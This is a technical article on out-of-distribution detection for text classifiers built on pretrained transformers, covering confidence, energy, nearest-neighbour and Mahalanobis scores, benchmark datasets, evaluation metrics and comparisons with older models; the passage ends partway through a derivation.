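# Out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers built on pretrained transformers

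## The detection task, the kinds of shift and the measures of success

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of 150 possible actions for a request to a virtual assistant. It does this even when none of the labels fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising text that fits none of the labels, so that the system using the classifier can decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase or call in a person. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) describes a personal finance assistant that receives a request it doesn't support. The classifier matches the request to a supported intent (the action a user wants, such as checking a balance), and the user gets an unrelated reply.

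### Classifiers built on pretrained transformers

A transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. Developers pretrain it on a large body of general text by having it predict tokens. In encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, each token's vector reflects the text on both sides of it. Decoder-only models such as GPT and LLaMA learn to predict the next token, and each vector reflects only the token itself and the text before it. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) match encoders with tasks like classification and decoder-only models with text generation, though a classifier can use vectors from either.

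A text's embedding is the vector that represents the whole text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used RoBERTa's vector for the special token that opens every input; averaging the vectors of all the tokens gave almost the same detection results. To build a classifier, developers add a final layer that turns the embedding into one number per label, called a logit. They then usually fine-tune the network, meaning they train it further on labelled examples of the task. A frozen model keeps its pretrained weights.

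The softmax function converts the logits f₁ to fₙ of a classifier with n labels into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ)]

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known labels, and the exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. A classifier's confidence can therefore easily be high even when the input fits none of the labels. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

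### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a function s(x), which gives each text x a score, and a threshold λ. Here, a higher score means less familiar text, so the detector flags x as OOD when s(x) is above λ and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. Several of the papers give familiar text the higher score instead, which only reverses the direction of the comparison.

In-distribution (ID) text comes from the same source as the classifier's task data and has the same set of labels. Uppaal and colleagues explicitly exclude pretraining data from this definition, so text can be out-of-distribution (OOD) even if the underlying model was pretrained on similar text. For example, RoBERTa's pretraining text probably contained plenty of film reviews, but a film review is still OOD for a RoBERTa classifier that sorts discussion-group posts by subject.

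Most researchers set the threshold on ID text alone, commonly so that the detector accepts 95% of it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) picks a tolerable error rate α, sorts the scores of n reference texts from low to high, and sets the threshold at position n(1 − α). With 2,000 texts and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 1,900th score. This fixes roughly how many ID texts the detector will flag, but it gives no guarantee about how much OOD text the detector will miss. Larson and colleagues could also tune the threshold on a small set of real out-of-scope requests (requests that match no supported intent), but such examples are expensive to collect, and later unsupported requests may look nothing like them.

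### The scores

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It takes the classifier's probability for its top label and treats a low value as a warning:

s(x) = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₙ)

A classifier's confidence can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs even though a confidence of 91% does not mean a 91% chance of being right. Confidence tends to be lower on wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs than on correct answers, and detection relies only on that difference.

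MSP discards the overall size of the logits. Take a classifier with three labels. Logits of 12, 6 and 6 give a top probability of 99.5%, and so do logits of 6, 0 and 0, because softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size, the energy:

E(x) = −T · log[exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(fₙ/T)]

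T is a temperature, usually 1, and higher energy means a less familiar input. The two sets of logits above have energies of about −12 and −6. In a real example from the same work, an image classifier was almost equally confident about a familiar image and an unfamiliar one (1.0 and 0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. At T = 1, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so these differences partly cancel in MSP.

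Ordinary training does not determine the energy, however, because adding the same number to every logit shifts the energy but leaves the probabilities, and hence the training loss, unchanged. Whether energy beats MSP therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are mixed. On one standard image benchmark, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, Liu and colleagues found that energy wrongly accepted 33% of OOD images, compared with 51% for MSP. On text, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, found almost no difference with an ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa (35.0% for MSP and 34.7% for energy). *TriScore* (2026) still treats energy as a standard method but identifies a further weakness, which is that some labels get larger logits than others whatever the input, and this affects the score. It proposes subtracting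 each label's average logit on ID data first.

The remaining scores work from the embedding h of a text and need no classification layer, so they also apply to a frozen model. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. Zhou and colleagues compare the new text with every embedding hᵢ in a reference set of ID texts and keep the best match:

s(x) = −max over i of cos(h, hᵢ), where cos(h, hᵢ) = h · hᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖hᵢ‖)

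Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use distance. They scale every embedding to length 1, z = h/‖h‖, sort the ID embeddings by their distance from the new one, and take the distance to the k-th nearest, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so with k = 1 and the same reference texts, this score and the cosine score rank all texts identically. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a stray ID text that lies near OOD texts. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 and k = 200 for their two smaller image benchmarks, whereas Uppaal and colleagues found that k = 1 worked best in all their RoBERTa experiments.

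Two other common scores are Mahalanobis distance and likelihood. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding lies from the average embedding of a class, scaled by how much ID embeddings vary in each direction. Likelihood is the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

### The recurring datasets

To test a detector, researchers need texts they already know to be ID or OOD. They either pair two existing datasets, treating one as ID and the other as OOD, or leave some classes of a single dataset out of training and use texts from those classes as OOD examples at test time. Studies often reuse the same few datasets.

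Four of the datasets contain requests to automated assistants. CLINC150, by Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains such as banking and travel, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the same style ("how are my sports teams doing"). SNIPS has 14,484 requests to a voice assistant but only seven intents and no out-of-scope requests, so researchers hold out some of the intents to serve as out-of-scope. BANKING77 consists of questions from bank customers under 77 intents, and since all of them concern banking, any held-out intent is similar to a known one. ROSTD supplies out-of-scope requests that people wrote for an assistant handling alarms, reminders and the weather.

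The other five come from general text classification. 20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from online discussion groups on 20 subjects, including motorcycles and space. SST-2 contains short excerpts from professional film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. IMDB contains 50,000 full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers, with the same two labels. NewsCategory contains HuffPost news items in 41 categories. RTE contains pairs of texts, each labelled by whether the first text implies the second. Detection experiments usually join each pair into one text and use it as an out-of-distribution example.

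### Near and far, semantic and background

One of the two ways researchers sort OOD text is by origin. In a far shift, the text comes from a different domain or dataset than the training data, as when a classifier trained on newsgroup posts receives a pair of sentences from RTE. In a near shift, the text comes from the same domain but has a new label, as when a classifier trained on HuffPost's politics and entertainment stories receives a HuffPost story about food.

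The other way to classify shifts is by what has changed in the text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which do not. A semantic shift changes the features that the labels depend on, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes style, topic or source and leaves the labels valid. Their example is a sentiment classifier for film reviews that is given book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise although "movie" has become "book".

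A near shift is semantic by definition because it introduces labels that the classifier lacks. A far shift can be semantic, background or both.

If background features are independent of the label y and of the semantic features φ, they do not affect the classifier's ideal output, and p(y | x) is proportional to p(φ | y) · p(y). A perfect classifier would then be equally confident about the book review and a film review using the same words of praise, so MSP could not tell them apart. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that real features do not divide so cleanly, and they treat the split between background and semantic features as a simplification.

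Researchers disagree on whether background shift should count as OOD. Zhou and colleagues mainly reserve the term for texts whose true label is not among the classifier's labels, so when they use SST-2 and IMDB, they never treat either as OOD for the other. Uppaal and colleagues use that pair as their test of background shift. A detector that flags every SST-2 excerpt sent to an IMDB classifier would therefore be correct on all those excerpts in Uppaal and colleagues' test, but would be raising false alarms by Zhou and colleagues' standards.

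Another criticism of far-shift tests is that many are unrealistic because they pair datasets from unrelated tasks. Arora and colleagues excluded such pairs because, they argued, users generally know what a system is for. Few people would type an RTE sentence pair into a topic classifier, for example. Good results on these pairs are evidence that a detector can catch stray or misrouted text, but much weaker evidence that it can catch an unsupported request to a banking assistant that sounds like banking.

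### Two neighbouring problems

Selective prediction means abstaining whenever the classifier is likely to be wrong, whatever the source of the text. This goal only partly overlaps with OOD detection. A sarcastic film review may deserve abstention even though it is ID, and a book review may get the right label even though it is OOD. A score can also be good at predicting errors but mediocre at spotting new subjects. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both problems with a simple pre-transformer classifier that knew 15 of the 20 newsgroups. In 89% of random pairs of a wrongly and a correctly classified post, confidence was lower for the wrongly classified one. In pairs of a post from the five unknown groups and a post from the known ones, confidence was lower for the unknown-group post 75% of the time.

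OOD detection is also closely related to generalisation. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, divide robustness into generalising to OOD text, meaning labelling it correctly where a correct label exists, and detecting it where none does. Which of the two is wanted depends on how accurately the classifier labels the new text. A RoBERTa model that Arora and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 labelled 93.8% of SST-2 texts correctly and 92.0% of IMDB reviews, so rejecting the reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. Another was fine-tuned on a large dataset for the same kind of task as RTE, and its accuracy fell from 90.1% on that dataset to 67.5% on RTE, where a warning would have been useful. Domain adaptation, which Yang and colleagues treat as a third problem, adjusts the model using data from the new domain, which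 a detector normally has to work without.

### AUROC and FPR95

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD texts caught against the share of ID texts wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD text gets a higher OOD score than a random ID text, so the pair percentages from the newsgroup experiment are AUROC values. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means that ID texts tend to get higher OOD scores than OOD texts do.

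AUROC also indicates how much harder some ID/OOD pairs are to separate than others. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on examples of both the ID and the OOD text, which real detectors don't have. Its AUROC was 100% on SST-2 against IMDB, but only 72% with the five largest NewsCategory categories as ID and the other 36 as OOD.

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts, so lower is better. Readers comparing papers need to check the definition, because some papers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD texts and measure how many ID texts are wrongly flagged. The name "FAR95" (false alarm or false acceptance rate) is used for both measures. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for the share of ID texts flagged, and Zhou and colleagues use it for the share of OOD texts accepted.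 "FPR95" can be ambiguous too, since *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines the false positive rate with OOD as the positive class.

| Work | Name of the measure | Held at 95% | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich | FPR95 | OOD caught | ID flagged |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | FAR95 | OOD caught | ID flagged |
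| Arora and colleagues | FAR95 | OOD caught | ID flagged |
| Liu and colleagues | FPR95 | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
| Zhou and colleagues | FAR95 | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
| Sun and colleagues | FPR95 | ID accepted | OOD accepted |
| Uppaal and colleagues | FPR95 | ID accepted | OOD accepted |

The two versions can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose that 90% of OOD texts score higher than every ID text, and that the scores of the other 10% have the same distribution as those of ID texts. AUROC is then 95%. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts also accepts 95% of the overlapping OOD texts, which is 9.5% of all OOD texts. To catch 95% of OOD texts, the detector must flag half of the overlapping ones, and therefore half of all ID texts. Papers could report either 9.5% or 50% for this detector, depending on which version they use.

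### What the measures leave out

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD text is, but the share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on it heavily. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are out of scope. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of valid requests and 10% of out-of-scope ones, an FPR95 of 10%, which would be a respectable result. The detector then flags 490 of the 9,800 valid requests and 180 of the 200 out-of-scope ones, so about 27% of its 670 flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct while still catching 90% of out-of-scope requests, it could flag at most 180 valid requests, or 1.8% of them.

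This is hard to see in benchmark results because benchmarks contain so much OOD text. The standard CLINC150 test set has 4,500 valid requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones, so 18% of its requests are out-of-scope, compared with 2% in the example. On this test set, the same detector would flag 225 valid and 900 out-of-scope requests, and 80% of its flags would be right.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, and also reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD texts that are flagged. AUPR depends on the mix of OOD and ID texts in the test set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD example for every five ID ones, and AUPR measured at that ratio overstates what a user would get if only one text in fifty were OOD.

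The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the system handles flagged requests. Larson and colleagues reported recall on out-of-scope requests, arguing that a missed one produces a completely wrong response while a false alarm only prompts the user to try again. In the example above, 490 users would be asked to try again so that 180 others could avoid a wrong answer. If flagged requests went to a human reviewer instead, nearly three out of four would be ones the assistant could have handled.

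## Pretrained transformers compared with models trained from scratch

Any classifier that outputs probabilities has an MSP score, so researchers can swap a pretrained transformer for an older kind of model and see how detection changes. The simplest alternative is a bag-of-words model, which uses only how often each word occurs. Other models start from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector learned from a large body of text. A classifier can average these vectors or feed them to a small neural network. The usual choices are an LSTM, which processes the text in order and updates a running memory, and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words.

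### Sentiment classifiers given unrelated text

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers of all these kinds on the film-review excerpts of SST-2, and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same data. They used MSP to separate SST-2 test excerpts from five sources of OOD text: 20 Newsgroups posts, sentence pairs from RTE and the similar dataset SNLI, image captions from Multi30K, and English sentences from the translation dataset WMT16. The false-alarm rate is the share of SST-2 excerpts flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD texts. Random scores would give a rate of 95%. All figures in the table are percentages, and the means cover the five OOD sources.

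| Classifier | SST-2 accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean false alarms | False alarms on 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 80.6 | 54.2 | 88.4 | 100 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 81.4 | 51.8 | 86.2 | 100 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 80.3 | 64.5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 | 49.3 | 92.2 | 94 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 87.4 | 60.4 | 85.4 | 90 |
| CNN with word2vec | 85.3 | 69.5 | 66.9 | 61 |
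| CNN with GloVe | 84.8 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 71 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 88.1 | 33.0 | 35 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.4 | 30.5 | 29 |
| RoBERTa Large | 95.6 | 88.7 | 43.0 | 22 |

To catch 95% of the newsgroup posts, the three simplest models had to flag almost every film-review excerpt. The bag-of-words model's AUROC on these posts was 17%, so it was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review. Reversing its score would have raised this AUROC to 83%, but would have lowered its AUROC on image captions from 77% to 23%. The CNNs did clearly better than chance, with a mean AUROC of about 70%.

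Every transformer beat chance on every source, but none cleanly separated the OOD texts from the SST-2 excerpts. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the OOD texts, even BERT Large, which had the fewest false alarms on average, flagged 30.5% of the SST-2 excerpts. RoBERTa flagged 61% of them in the test with captions and 65% in the one with WMT16 sentences, about the same as the CNN with GloVe (63% in both). Yet RoBERTa's AUROC was much higher (89% and 83%, compared with 73% and 74% for the CNN). RoBERTa probably assigned very high confidence to a small share of the OOD texts, so catching 95% of all the OOD texts required a very strict threshold.

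### Intent classifiers given unsupported requests

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on requests to automated assistants and also varied the OOD score. For the SNIPS dataset, they held out randomly chosen intents that made up about a quarter of the data. The CNN and LSTM used GloVe vectors. The comparison also included a likelihood ratio between two LSTM language models, one trained on the ID requests and the other on the same requests with random noise added. Each AUROC below is a percentage averaged over ten runs.

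| Classifier and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words, MSP | 91.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| LSTM, MSP | 90.9 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| LSTM likelihood ratio | 91.4 | 97.7 | 83.5 |
| CNN, MSP | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| CNN, Mahalanobis distance | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, MSP | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

On CLINC150, replacing the CNN and MSP with RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance adds 4.3 points, 70–75% of which comes from the change of model. Switching from the CNN to RoBERTa adds 3.0 points with MSP and 3.2 with Mahalanobis distance, whereas switching from MSP to Mahalanobis distance adds 1.1 points for the CNN and 1.3 for RoBERTa. At a threshold that accepts 95% of valid requests, the CNN with MSP wrongly accepts 24.4% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 12.5% for RoBERTa with MSP and 7.3% for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis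 distance.

The gain is harder to divide on the other two datasets. On ROSTD, changing the score adds 2.9 points for the CNN but only 0.5 for RoBERTa, which had almost no room left to improve. On SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance raises RoBERTa's AUROC by 2.3 points and lowers the CNN's by 6.6, although the CNN's result varied widely (87.1 ± 9.4). Mahalanobis distance works best when the embeddings of each intent form a tight cluster far from the others, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that RoBERTa's clusters were better separated than the CNN's. A detector that uses only the classifier's confidence therefore cannot use part of RoBERTa's advantage.

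With MSP, RoBERTa outperforms the bag-of-words model by 5.6 points on CLINC150 and by 34.5 points in the SST-2 tests. The lead is smaller on CLINC150 mainly because the bag-of-words model already does well there. It puts only 8.5% of ID/OOD pairs in the wrong order, and RoBERTa reduces this to 2.9%, or by about two thirds. In the SST-2 tests, RoBERTa reduces the error from 45.8% to 11.3%, or by three quarters, so the relative improvements on the two benchmarks are similar.

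A simple model finds unsupported requests easier to spot than newsgroup posts, even though the posts look nothing like film reviews. This is probably because the words of a request usually reveal its intent, so a request for something else contains few words that point strongly to any known label. But a post about motorcycles can easily contain "great" or "terrible", which a sentiment classifier treats as strong evidence whatever the subject. The number of labels seems to matter less. When Podolskiy and colleagues grouped ROSTD's 12 intents into three, the bag-of-words model's AUROC rose from 94.2% to 98.0%.

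### Topic classifiers given new topics

Transformers had a much smaller lead in *kFolden* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), which tested topic classifiers on near shifts, with OOD text from topics left out of training. In one test, the classifiers were trained on four categories of news (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and the OOD articles came from categories such as health and entertainment. MSP gave an AUROC of 79.6% with a GloVe-based CNN and 82.5% with RoBERTa. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, with five topics in training and five left out, the AUROCs were 80.4% and 83.8%.

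These gains were small even though there was room for improvement. RoBERTa corrected only 14% of the pairs that the CNN ordered wrongly in the news test and 18% in the Yahoo! test, compared with about half on CLINC150. On a harder news test, the CNN scored 62.9% and RoBERTa 65.5%, but these low scores are partly due to the test's labels. The "new" categories included "Europe" and "software and development", and many articles in them would reasonably fit the known labels for world news or science and technology.

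### What else differs between the models

Fine-tuned transformers did better than the older classifiers in all three comparisons, by margins that varied with the task. It is harder to establish that pretraining is the cause, because BERT and a CNN also differ in architecture, size and training data. Architecture alone can have a large effect. With the same GloVe vectors, the CNN's AUROC was 12 points higher than the LSTM's in the SST-2 tests and more than 21 points higher on ROSTD.

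Most of the older models were trained only partly from scratch, because their inputs were GloVe or word2vec vectors that had already been learned from large bodies of text. Only the bag-of-words model did without such vectors. The comparisons are therefore mostly between networks with pretrained inputs and networks that are pretrained throughout.

A direct test would compare the detection scores of two identical transformers trained on the same labelled data, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. None of the three comparisons includes the model that starts from random weights.

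Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared a pretrained transformer with a CNN on DNA instead of language. Their classifiers sorted sequences of 250 DNA letters into ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD sequences came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a BERT-style transformer to fill in masked letters and then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the transformer's AUROC was 77.5% and the CNN's was 64.7%. With MSP, the transformer's was 73.5% and the CNN's was 65.8%.

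Fort and colleagues pretrained this transformer on the task's unlabelled training and validation sequences, not on a large outside collection. The result is therefore evidence that a detector can improve on a CNN without broad outside data. It does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because they also changed the architecture and did not report a transformer trained from random weights. The validation set also contained bacteria from outside the ten classes, so the model may have seen some unfamiliar kinds of sequence during pretraining.

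Frozen models provide better evidence that pretraining contributes to out-of-distribution detection. Uppaal and colleagues found that RoBERTa's embeddings, without fine-tuning, separated 20 Newsgroups posts from RTE sentence pairs with an FPR95 of 0%, although they were much worse at detecting new classes from the same domain. Pretraining is the obvious source of this separation, unless the same network with random weights would also separate such different texts.

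### Controls that keep the same network

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) provides a fairly direct test in image classifiers, comparing MSP detection with and without pretraining, using averages over five runs. For a classifier of the small images in CIFAR-10, pretraining improved AUROC on all seven OOD sets. For Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied classes, the mean over eight sets rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%, and four of the eight got worse. That increase came entirely from one set of random noise images, where AUROC rose from 49.4% to 67.4%, while the mean over the other seven sets fell very slightly.

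In text, the closest control points the other way. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, took the architecture of GPT-2 small, a decoder-only model, and trained it on ID text alone. One version started from GPT-2's pretrained weights and the other from random weights. Each text's OOD score was its average negative log-probability per token, so a text that the model found improbable counted as unfamiliar. The version trained from scratch did better on all three of these datasets:

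| ID data | AUROC, pretrained and fine-tuned (%) | AUROC, trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 89.8 | 91.7 |
| SST | 92.7 | 96.6 |
| ROSTD | 98.7 | 99.1 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes the model to text resembling the OOD examples, so the model gives those examples high probabilities too. Their best detector still benefited from what a pretrained model had learned. It started from random weights and learned to imitate the outputs and internal vectors of the pretrained, fine-tuned model, reaching 98.0% AUROC on SST. When they started this imitator from pretrained weights instead, AUROC fell to 94.1%.

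This control keeps the network the same, but it concerns a language model's probabilities rather than a classifier's confidence or embeddings. Familiarity with many kinds of text clearly hurts detection when the score is the probability of the text itself. It could still help a classifier by separating the embeddings of new subjects from those of the known classes.

*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compared pretrained RoBERTa and T5 (another transformer) with the same networks trained from random weights. It studied calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that pretraining consistently raised confidence in wrong answers. This qualifies an earlier, more favourable finding in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), where calibration errors for BERT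 and RoBERTa on text from other domains were up to 3.5 times lower than those of baseline models. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier favourable results came from difficult datasets, on which pretraining still improved accuracy a lot, and from measures that did not assess wrong answers separately.

Detection with MSP depends on the difference between ID and OOD confidence, so higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily make it worse. When a text's true label is missing from the classifier's list, every answer is wrong. Suppose pretraining raises average confidence from 70% to 80% on such OOD texts and from 75% to 98% on ID texts. The classifier is then more confident in its wrong answers, but the two groups are probably easier to separate. Chen and colleagues' control therefore doesn't show whether pretraining helps or hurts detection.

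In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a small ELECTRA transformer on ten tasks from three starting points: random weights, pretraining on the task's own text without its labels, and standard pretraining on Wikipedia and books. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, accuracy was 91.8%, 94.3% and 93.7% respectively. Averaged over the ten tasks, pretraining on the task's own text improved accuracy as much as standard pretraining did. Much of the benefit that people attribute to huge collections of text may therefore come from the exercise of predicting missing words.

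Krishna and colleagues did not measure OOD detection, and similar accuracy does not guarantee similar detection. On 15% of the examples in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, either the model pretrained on the task's text or the standard one was right, but not both. For two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, the figure was only 6–7%. The control also has a practical problem, because in their experiments RoBERTa trained from random weights got 31.8% on MNLI, about what guessing would give with three labels. Comparing its detection with a pretrained model's would mostly measure its failure to learn the task.

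### Explanations for the transformers' advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that better classifiers are simply better detectors, and their SST-2 results support them. The LSTM with word2vec was more accurate than either CNN but had an AUROC at least 20 points lower, and RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT Large but raised more false alarms. In Li and colleagues' Yahoo! test, RoBERTa had half the CNN's classification error (5.3% against 10.6%) but was only modestly better at detection. Fort and colleagues compared two pretrained image transformers that had almost the same accuracy (89.0% and 88.7%) but AUROCs of 88.8% and 93.1% with Mahalanobis distance.

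The amount of pretraining text does not fully explain the difference either. Hendrycks and colleagues note that BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe learned from about 840 billion. Model size has a modest effect. In the SST-2 tests, BERT Large's mean AUROC was 0.3 points above BERT Base's, and the mean for DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, was 5 points below BERT Base's.

Hendrycks et al. and Podolskiy et al. both suggest that diverse pretraining data helps. RoBERTa's pretraining data was larger and more varied than BERT's, and on CLINC150 RoBERTa reached 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 97.3% for BERT Base. However, RoBERTa's training method also differed from BERT's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. In the SST-2 tests, RoBERTa had almost the same mean AUROC as BERT Large and more false alarms. The DNA experiment also produced a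 sizeable gain without diverse outside data, though it used a new architecture.

Hendrycks and colleagues also offer self-supervision as a partial explanation. A self-supervised model learns by predicting parts of its input, without human labels. They cite image experiments in which self-supervision greatly improved detection. But word2vec and GloVe also learn without human labels, so self-supervision alone does not distinguish BERT from the older models. Fort and colleagues tested two image transformers with similar accuracy, and the self-supervised one had the lower AUROC. It may matter more that BERT's pretraining covers the layers that combine words in context, whereas an LSTM or CNN has to learn to combine them from the task data alone. This would fit the SST-2 and intent results, but so would the change of architecture.

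Fort and colleagues also suggest that large-scale pretraining makes classifiers less likely to learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. However, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a case where a pretrained transformer, DistilBERT, relied more heavily on a shortcut than a simple linear model did. The paper compares the two on a widely used collection of real and fake news. DistilBERT did better when the articles were split randomly into training and test sets, and marginally better when the test articles came from a different period. When the test articles covered different topics, it did much worse than the linear model, even on measures that allow for a change in the proportion of fake articles. Its F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9995 on the validation data and 0.26 on the new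 topics. The experiment tested classification, not OOD detection.

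## How Mahalanobis distance works and what it assumes

Mahalanobis distance gave the best results in the intent experiments of Podolskiy and colleagues, and it requires only the embeddings and labels of the training texts. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed it as an OOD score for image classifiers, and text researchers adopted it with few changes. Much of the later analysis also used images, and it is often unclear how far the findings apply to text.

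### Deriving the score

Lee and colleagues model the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian cloud, which is densest at the class mean and thins out along a bell curve in every direction. Each class has its own mean, but all the clouds share one size, shape and orientation. To fit the model, they average the embeddings of each class i to get its mean μᵢ. They then subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix of what remains:

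Σ = (1/N) · sum over all N training texts of (h − μᵢ)(h − μᵢ)ᵀ

For BERT Base, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, Σ is a 768-by-768 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = min over i of (h − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

Because the covariance matrix is inverted, a deviation adds little to the score in directions where ID embeddings vary widely and a lot in directions where they barely vary. *ReMaD* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening, which transforms the space so that ID embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction. Straight-line distance in the new space equals Mahalanobis distance in the original space.

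The score can also be interpreted in terms of probability density. Under the Gaussian model, the log-density of an embedding in class i equals minus half its squared distance from μᵢ, plus a constant that depends only on Σ. Since all classes share Σ, the class with the nearest mean gives the embedding the highest density. A high score means the embedding has low density under every class.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The distance at the final layer reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Adding distances from earlier layers and slightly changing each image's pixels to move it closer to the nearest class raised the AUROC to 99.1%, their best result. Podolskiy and colleagues applied the distance to text without either addition.

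### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and two-dimensional embeddings. The class means are (0, 0) and (0, 6). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(4, 0.25).

The points A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 1.5) are both nearest to the first mean. Their squared Euclidean distances from it are 3² = 9 and 1.5² = 2.25, so A is more unusual by this measure. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/4 = 2.25 and 1.5²/0.25 = 9, which makes B the more unusual point instead. A is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is common, while B is three standard deviations away because the class hardly varies in that direction.

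### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by its connection to the softmax classifier, which comes from a classical method called linear discriminant analysis. If class i makes up a share πᵢ of the data, Bayes' rule says that the probability of class i given the embedding h is proportional to

πᵢ · exp[−½ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)]

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms: −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h, μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹h and −½ μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹μᵢ. The term −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is a softmax over logits that are linear in h:

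fᵢ = wᵢᵀh + bᵢ, where wᵢ = Σ⁻¹μᵢ and bᵢ = −½ μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹μᵢ + log πᵢ

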